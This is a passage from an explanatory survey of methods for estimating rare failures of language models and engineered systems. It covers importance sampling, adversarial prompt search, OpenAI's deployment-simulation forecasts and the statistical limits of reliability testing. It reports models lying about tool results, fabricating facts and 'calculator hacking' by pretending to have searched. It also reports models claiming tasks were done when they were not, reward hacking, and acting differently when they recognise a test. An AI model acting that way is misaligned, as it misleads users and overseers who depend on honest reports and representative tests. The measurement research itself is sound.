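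All these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A developer can try to ensure this by testing on past traffic, but users may find new uses for the model or adapt their prompts to get around its safeguards. The longest extrapolations also covered only about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would be too expensive. A related test used forecasts to decide which model should generate attack prompts. The forecasts slightly overestimated the risk, and the error grew with longer extrapolations.

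### Sampling from an altered model

A forecast of this kind needs accurate elicitation probabilities for the test prompts. If a prompt produces a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, ordinary sampling needs about a million responses to estimate that probability with a relative standard error of 10%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of a rare response to a fixed prompt from fewer samples.

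They first tested how much a single response can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any special wording to get round the models' safety training. Another model judged whether each response was harmful. The table compares one response made only of the highest-scoring tokens with 10,000 random samples:

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
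|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues drew responses from a proposal model, an altered copy of the model under test that gives harmful responses more often. They made it by shifting the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They weighted each harmful response y to a prompt x by the usual importance weight, p(y | x) / q(y | x), where p and q are the response's probabilities under the original and altered models.

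As in a long simulation, the weight is a product of many ratios, here one per token. Two adjustments limit how much it can vary. The proposal can mix the altered model's probabilities with the original's at each token, and it can switch entirely to the original model after a set number of tokens, which makes every later ratio 1. If the original model makes up half the mixture, no ratio before the switch can exceed 2, so switching after ten tokens would limit the weight to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Angell and colleagues used a version of the cross-entropy method to choose the size of the shift, the mixture and the switching point.

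With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary Monte Carlo and could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. In tests on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up information), it was at least as accurate as Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for the rarer behaviour.

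The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities. When the probability of a harmful response is 10⁻⁴, the 10,000 ordinary samples used as a reference contain only one on average. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which those samples contained no harmful responses, so the comparison omits many of the cases where importance sampling would be most useful.

The judge's errors can also limit how low the estimate goes. If the judge wrongly classifies one safe response in 1,000 as harmful, a prompt that never produces harm will appear to do so about 0.1% of the time, however many samples the tester takes. Shifting activations requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

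An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful responses. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated chance of a harmful response was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the most harmful rewording.

They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

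1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions were close to the observed values. This task was easier than the forecasting by Jones and colleagues, because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. A random split would also make prediction easier by putting rewordings of nearly every request in both groups.

### Responses as rare as one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer responses to a fixed prompt. Their proposal is a copy of the model with changed weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They train it in repeated rounds to maximise

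S − λR

S is a score that rises as the event becomes more likely, and R measures how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's. The factor λ sets the balance between them. The event remains too rare if λ is too large, but if λ is too small, the copy produces the event often in only a few ways and the estimate misses the others. The algorithm raises λ when the effective sample size falls below a target and lowers λ when the size exceeds it.

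S does not have to identify the event exactly. If the event were an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, S could reward any attempt to delete data. The copy would then also produce attempts made without the extra permissions, which the final estimate would count as zero. It would be more dangerous if S ignored some ways of causing the event, because the copy might almost never produce those cases.

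Yang and colleagues needed events whose true probabilities they could check. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular token anywhere in a short text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so even a text without the chosen token can be used to estimate the event's probability. If the token had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten steps, the text would contribute about 10⁻⁹ to the estimate. Averaging these contributions over many texts gave reference values with relative standard errors of about 1% for the rarest events.

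The table shows results for GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. It gives the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. The first two rows are averages over ten events. The last column compares total computing cost, including the cost of training the copy:

| Event | Probability | Monte Carlo samples | Iterative unalignment samples | Saving in computation |
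|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10-token text | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| One token, 50-token text | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in a set order | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | none |

For the last event, training the copy meant the method took about 60 times as much computation as Monte Carlo, so the method is worthwhile only for events rare enough to justify the training. Events with three tokens in any order were harder than those with a set order, because the copy has to produce every order in roughly the right proportions.

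The method also worked on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters, although the gains were generally smaller. The cross-entropy method was not measurably more efficient than Monte Carlo for single tokens in 50-token texts. Yang and colleagues also tried a method that explores whole texts by repeatedly changing them, but it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

These tests show that importance sampling can work at probabilities near 10⁻⁹. They do not show that it is as accurate for harmful behaviour, which can take many more forms than the appearance of a word. For most harmful behaviour, there is also no independent way to check an estimate this small.

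### Rare prompts and fixed responses

In Wu and Hilton's version of the problem, only the prompt varies, and its tokens are drawn independently from a specified distribution. The task is to estimate the probability that the model's next token will be a particular target token. In the tests, this probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of method. One uses importance sampling to search for prompts that produce the target token. For the rarest targets, it often finds none and estimates the probability as zero. The other uses the model's final activations, which determine every token's score. It divides each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different prompts, so a thousand prompts give a million combinations. This method treats the two parts as independent and can overestimate the probability when they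 are not.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) also works with activations, but uses multilevel splitting. It measures how close an activation is to failure by subtracting the highest score of any other token from the target token's score. A positive difference means the target token has the highest score. The algorithm starts with activations typical of the prompt distribution. At each stage, it copies some of them and makes small random changes to the copies. A fitted probability distribution keeps the changed activations within a plausible range, though some may not correspond to any real prompt.

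Wu and Hilton compared the methods on 256 target tokens, eight prompt distributions and three small models with one, two or four layers. They took the reference probabilities from a run of about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is expected only about four times in that run, so its reference probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

The best method depended on how the comparison treated different errors. A common measure of error is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu proposed a measure that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate r, it is

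loss = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from q to r

The small constant ε prevents an infinite loss at zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With α at 1.5, the loss penalizes a tenfold error about equally in either direction. With α at 2, it penalizes a tenfold underestimate about 4.8 times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

At 1.5, multilevel splitting had the lowest loss for the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method for the two-layer model. At 2, Wu and Hilton's method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who mainly fears missing a dangerous failure might therefore prefer Wu and Hilton's method even though it is less accurate, but a developer choosing which of many failures to investigate might not.

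### Prompts generated from random numbers

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the rarity of prompts for full-sized models that a tester can only query. Their method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a second, often much smaller model, called the surrogate. Few users would write the resulting strings of tokens, but every tester can draw from exactly the same distribution.

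The failures were responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that consisted almost entirely of repetition. RareTrap estimates their probability as follows:

1. Test 200 random prompts. If at least 20 fail, report the share that failed and stop.
2. Otherwise, test 800 more and keep the 100 that came closest to failure.
3. Make small changes to the random numbers behind these prompts to produce 900 new ones that are at least as close to failure.
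4. Repeat the selection and changes until at least 10% of the prompts in a set fail.

Each selection keeps a tenth of the prompts. If three selections are needed and 41% of the final set fails, the estimated failure probability is 0.1³ × 0.41 = 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. Eshra and colleagues obtained this estimate for repetition by Qwen3-14B, using 3,700 prompts.

They tested ten models with public weights and two commercial ones. The table gives some of the estimates for responses of at least 20,000 tokens, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate:

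| Model | Estimated probability | Prompts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 3,700 |

The models with public weights always chose their highest-scoring token, so their figures measure only the rarity of the prompts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded with some randomness, so their figures also reflect how rarely a given prompt produces the failure. A safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its estimate applies to the model and filter together.

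Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary Monte Carlo sampling in four cases. In each, the average of five RareTrap estimates was within the 95% confidence interval from Monte Carlo. They did not make this comparison for much smaller probabilities.

Changing the surrogate greatly changed the estimated failure rate. When Nemotron-Nano-9B was its own surrogate, it produced an overlong response to 54.5% of prompts. When Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate, the estimate was 0.93%. Each figure applies only to its own prompt distribution, so neither is a general failure rate for the model. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

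### Optimised prompts and the propensity bound

A developer can also look for rare behaviour by optimising prompts to produce it. Jones and colleagues warn that this can find behaviour too rare ever to come up in practice. It can also miss behaviour that does come up, if the search covers the wrong kinds of prompt or stops before finding the most effective one.

As in falsification, the first problem is that the search looks for a high e(x) and ignores p(x). Suppose it finds a string of 40 tokens that always produces a harmful response. If users drew tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, that exact string would appear about once in 10¹⁸⁸ prompts. As with the ten-reading car, the risk depends on the total probability of all the strings that have the same effect.

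One response is to restrict the search to realistic prompts. Transluce, an AI research organisation, does this with a measure called the propensity bound, which gives a lower bound on how readily a model shows a behaviour in response to realistic prompts generated by another model. A bound of this kind can come from a proposal, q, that produces only responses with the behaviour:

log e(x) ≥ average of log(p(y | x) / q(y | x)) over responses y drawn from q

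Suppose a prompt has ten possible harmful responses, each with a probability of one in a million, so its elicitation probability is one in 100,000. A proposal that produces all ten equally often gives a lower bound of exactly one in 100,000. If the proposal produces only one of them, the bound is one in a million, which is still correct but ten times too low as an estimate.

A high bound is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. If the bound for a generated prompt is 5%, the model shows the behaviour in at least one in 20 responses to that prompt. If the bound is one in a billion, the behaviour may be very rare, or the proposal may have missed the most common ways it occurs. The number of users affected also depends on how often people write prompts like the generated one.

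## Do test failures predict how often a language model fails in use?

The share of tests that a language model fails is usually a poor guide to how often it fails in use, because testers tend to choose prompts likely to cause failures. Replaying a random sample of real conversations with a new model gives a more realistic estimate. OpenAI researchers predicted large rises and falls in misbehaviour better with this method than with difficult prompts. However, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that its failure rates would match the previous model's. The method also cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

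### Failure counts from an adaptive search

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a red-teaming system in which one language model writes test prompts, the model under test responds, and a third model judges the response. The system uses the results to choose what to test next. In most rounds after a first pass through all the risk categories, it draws a random number for each category from

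θ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

where n is the number of tests in that category so far and f is the number of failures. It then tests the category with the highest draw. The average draw is (f + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.75 for a category with eight failures in ten tests and 0.08 for one with none. Later tests therefore concentrate on categories in which the model has already failed, and the overall failure rate rises.

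The rate also depends on which models write and judge the tests. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Kimi K2.6, with every combination of seven prompt writers and seven judges. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%. When the judges scored responses to the original, unadapted prompts, the rate was between 0% and 5.5%.

Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not estimate how often failures occur in real deployments. Importance sampling could correct for the choice of prompts only if the tester knew how likely each one was in both testing and use. Nobody knows how often users would write the prompts that CART generates.

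### Failure rates on difficult prompts

A fixed set of difficult prompts can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI tests its models on real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4. The table shows six of the nine types of disallowed content they compared:

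| Type of content | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Harassment was about 330 times as common on the difficult prompts as in use, and graphic violence was about 1,200 times as common, so no single conversion factor would convert the test rates into the rates in use. Sexual content was the most common failure in use but only the third most common in the test. Two types of failure occurred in real conversations but never in the test.

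### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested an alternative called deployment simulation. It estimates prevalence, the share of real uses in which a behaviour occurs, before a model's release:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
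3. Search these responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and add any important ones to the list of known kinds.
4. Use another model to grade each response for every kind on the list. The share of responses that show a behaviour is the forecast of its prevalence.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The method directly estimates the previous section's sum of p(x) × e(x). Real users supply prompts in proportion to p(x), and the new model generates one response to each.

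The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of disallowed or harmful content, and nine were forms of misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, API use and conversations with file attachments, so the results may not apply to those uses.

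The study used the same grader for the forecasts and for the rates they were compared with. If the grader missed half the cases of a behaviour in both, the forecast would still look accurate. The study therefore shows how well replay predicts the graded rate, which may differ from the true rate. To detect deceptive behaviour, the grader also relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. That text could omit the model's intentions.

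### Fixing the forecasts in advance

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. They report that nobody on the team looked at the real rates used to check the forecasts until the next day. They made the comparisons for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

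After seeing the GPT-5.4 results, they found an error in the estimates from difficult prompts and a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. Correcting these mistakes improved the results of the methods they were comparing with replay.

### Predicting rises and falls

The clearest evidence for replay comes from large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

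Only four of the 13 cases involved GPT-5.4, the model with forecasts fixed in advance. Replay was right in all four and the difficult prompts in two. Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where every model had zero failures, so the test gave no direction. Excluding extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. With small changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

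### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts differed from the actual rates by a median factor of 1.5. For example, a forecast of 15 failures per 100,000 responses would be off by this factor if the actual rate were 10 per 100,000.

Some of the errors for GPT-5.4 were much larger. This table compares six behaviours, with all rates per 100,000 responses:

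| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had performed a search. The forecast was for this behaviour to almost disappear, but it became more than three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far developers can rely on the method in its current form.

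They also compared replay with assuming that each behaviour would occur as often with GPT-5.4 as it had with GPT-5.2. Replay scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. With a p-value of 0.66, the test provided no evidence that replay was more accurate overall.

The score they used was the negative log-likelihood:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

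Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real responses, K is the number that showed the behaviour, and a lower score is better. Common behaviours affect the average most. Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking accounted for most of the differences in score between the two methods. Replay had a slightly better average before the team corrected the copying error for fabricated facts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

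Replay was closer to the real rate than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Replay is therefore more useful when a new model behaves differently, but a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change. The comparison for large changes also favours replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 there.

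Replay did somewhat better than the estimates from difficult prompts, with the better score for six of nine types of content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected the calculations after seeing the results. The difficult-prompt estimates were also fragile, since each came from a line fitted to data from only three earlier models.

### Where the errors came from

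A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Any difference between the rate in this replay and the real rate comes mainly from the simulation. Any difference between this replay and the one on GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the change in conversations.

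Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 responses in use. Replaying the new model on its own conversations gives a rate of 20, which is too low by a factor of 1.5 because of the simulation. Replaying it on the old model's conversations instead raises the rate to 25, a factor of 1.25. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 25 is too low by a factor of 1.2.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation's errors came mainly from software that generated responses differently from the live service. They have since changed that software. They also think that using only the most recent conversations might have reduced the errors that didn't come from the simulation.

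Tasks that use tools are harder to replay because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and network services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. So the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

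A separate model then tried to tell the real version of each task from the simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulation for the real version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the tool simulator had access to the original task record, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network services. Under these conditions, GPT-5.4 misbehaved in the simulations at rates similar to the real ones.

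OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own ChatGPT conversations. This measures how good the simulation is, but not how accurate a forecast for a new model would be. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

### Failures too rare to appear

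OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and have a 37% chance of containing none.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. If the simulation found no failure, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. A service with 50 million conversations a day would have about five of these failures daily.

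One proposed method is to sample risky conversations more often and then correct the estimate for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. Another option is to extrapolate from the worst test prompts. Neither method would help if the failure depended on a new tool that nobody had used in the older conversations.

New kinds of misbehaviour have to occur more often than known kinds before an audit can be expected to find them. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misalignment. They assumed the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, so if the assumption is correct, there are unlikely to be new kinds that occur more often than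 that.

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only new misalignment the researchers knew of across these releases. Replay would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but the result is retrospective and covers only one fairly common behaviour.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and this can distort the measured rate even if the test covers the right situations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate will be

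0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

The true rate in use is about five times higher. A test could also overestimate the rate, for example if a model treats an obviously artificial task as a game and takes actions it would otherwise avoid.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests were to GPT-5.2. They asked the model to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or tests. They also checked its chain of thought for reasoning about how others were overseeing it, which they call metagaming:

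| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Showed metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| A public set of coding tasks, SWE-Bench | 100% | 29% |

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The model often recognised that it was being tested from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. These results do not show how much this recognition changed the rate of misbehaviour. They also do not explain the poor forecasts from OpenAI's difficult prompts, which came from real conversations. A more plausible explanation is that those prompts were chosen because they had caused failures.

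Newer models' ability to recognise tests remains a problem. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found low rates of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra. The news outlet Transformer quotes Apollo as saying that these rates were not substantial evidence of how well aligned the model was, because it showed more awareness of being tested. OpenAI also describes test awareness as a limitation of its alignment results in the model's system card.

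Replay may reduce this problem. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of more serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison can predict behaviour in use only if the models treat the simulated tasks as they would real ones. The results from GPT-5.2 do not show that a more capable model would.

### Using public conversations

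OpenAI employees made all the comparisons with real ChatGPT rates described here, and outside researchers would need access to the private conversations to repeat them. The team therefore tested whether replay would work with WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations. WildChat's creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats.

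Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. Forecasts based on these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's chain of thought. For misalignment, forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 3.1 when graders couldn't see it and 2.5 when they could, but this difference was not statistically significant.

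In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also appeared in the WildChat data at a rate similar to the real one. However, errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours related to agentic work, such as falsely claiming to have completed a task. Most WildChat conversations are short and do not involve tools, so these failures have few chances to occur.

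Public conversations also allow comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations designed to reveal serious misalignment. In 53 of 55 pairs, the same model did better under both methods.

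This suggests that an artificial test can rank models in much the same order as ordinary conversations do, even if its failure rate is far from the real one. One explanation Sheahan and Carroll offer is that common failures may indicate a general tendency that also affects serious ones. Another is that Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common failures. Sheahan and Carroll had no real-world failure rates for the other companies' models, so they could not check whether either ranking matched how often those models fail in use.

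## How far can a claim that a failure is negligible be trusted?

A very small failure probability is usually less certain than its margin of error suggests. The margin of error accounts for chance in the simulated runs but not for mistakes in the model of the system's environment. A small estimate depends mostly on how that model treats extreme conditions, where engineers have little or no data, and a modest mistake there can make the estimate thousands of times too low. Testing in real operation doesn't rely on the model, but confirming the lowest failure rates this way would take impossibly long. Even an accurate estimate stops applying when the system's use changes or when people deliberately look for inputs that make it fail.

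### Estimates that depend on the tail

The ten-reading car collides when its errors sum to more than 15. Suppose the company that runs it has recorded the errors on 10,000 real trips. If the environment model is correct, about 22 of those trips will have a sum above 9, and the largest sum will typically be about 12. The company can use these records to check the model for sums up to about 12. But the calculated failure probability of 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ depends on the tail beyond 15, where the company has no data.

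Insurers have the same problem. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, give the example of 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than a million kroner between 1980 and 1990. An insurer pricing a contract that pays out only on losses above 50 million kroner would have just seven losses to base the price on.

Running more simulations does not help, because the simulated trips come from the same model. Importance sampling has the same limitation, since its weights use that model's likelihoods.

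### A correlation of 0.2

The model of the ten-reading car assumes that the errors are independent. In reality, errors on the same trip might tend to go the same way, for example because the sensor is slightly out of line that day. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum is

variance = 10 + 90ρ

The 10 comes from the individual errors, and the 90 comes from the pairs of errors, counting each pair twice. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 28 and the standard deviation is about 5.29. The collision threshold of 15 is then only 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, and the car collides on 0.23% of trips.

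| Correlation between errors | Failure probability | Compared with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 times |
| 0.05 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 times |
| 0.1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 280 times |
| 0.2 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 2,200 times |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10⁻² | 64,000 times |

In every row, each error on its own follows the standard normal distribution, so an engineer who checked the readings one at a time would find nothing wrong. Checking the sums would work better, because a correlation of 0.2 on every trip would nearly triple their variance, and a hundred recorded trips would be enough to show it.

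### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than an exponential curve. A common example is Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. If the car's errors followed this distribution, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, most would look normal. About 4.9% would be above 2 or below −2, compared with 4.6% under the normal distribution.

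But the chance that a single error exceeds 15 would rise from about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. About one trip in 30,000 would contain such an error, and more than half of those trips would end in a collision. These collisions alone would be at least 16 times as common as all collisions under the original model. The most likely failure would also change, from ten errors of 1.5 to one error of about 13 and nine small ones.

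A few thousand recorded readings would reveal this difference, because 1.2% of the errors, instead of 0.27%, would be larger than 3. That many readings could not rule out a rarer fault. If a reflection made one reading in a million too high by 20, the failure probability would be about ten times the original estimate, yet a record of 10,000 trips would have a 90% chance of containing no such reading. Warner and colleagues took the spread of their truck's sensor errors from a specification, but the spread does not determine the shape of the tail.

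### Shared causes

Correlation is hardest to detect when it occurs only in certain conditions. Suppose heavy rain affects one trip in 100 and gives the car's errors a correlation of 0.2, while on other trips they are independent. The failure probability is

0.99 × 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.0023 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁵

This is 23 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from rainy trips. Averaged over all trips, the correlation is only 0.002, and an engineer who did not examine rainy trips separately would need about 25,000 trips to notice it.

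*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a similar problem with backup software. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version is wrong once in a million executions and the errors are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same execution is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution per second, the system's failure probability is then about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the errors are not assumed to be independent, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

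Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

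Independence is also hard to confirm for very reliable software. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would imply a joint failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, or 1,000 times higher, a 100-year test would still probably contain no joint failure.

### Conditions missing from the model

Sampling from a model never produces a condition that the model leaves out. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for this, which is to estimate the probability that an assumption holds and treat every violation as a failure. If A means that the model covers the conditions on a trip, then

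P(fail) ≤ P(fail | A) + 1 − P(A)

If the ten-reading car's model covers 99.99% of trips, the upper limit on the probability of failure is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, almost 100 times the calculated probability. To support a claim of about one in a million, the company would have to show that the conditions the model leaves out are about that rare or that the car usually handles them safely.

Doubt about the model has a similar effect. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the errors are always independent and thinks that otherwise they have a correlation of 0.2. The calculation is the same as for the rain, so the engineer's overall probability of a collision on the next trip should be 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The risk to the company is very different, though, because rain would cause a fairly steady number of collisions, while the engineer's doubt means there is a 1% chance that the whole fleet is 2,200 times more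 dangerous than expected.

### How much testing can show

A test in real operation needs no environment model, because the conditions are real. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much such a test can show. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, λ, and that the system has run for t₀ hours without one. An observer who initially gives equal weight to every value of λ should then give it a probability density of t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of no failure in the next t hours is

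P(no failure in t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a test is the only evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Some aircraft systems are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Establishing a 50% chance that such a system will run for another 10⁹ hours without failing would take 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. The rule of three, which uses 95% confidence, would require three times as many hours.
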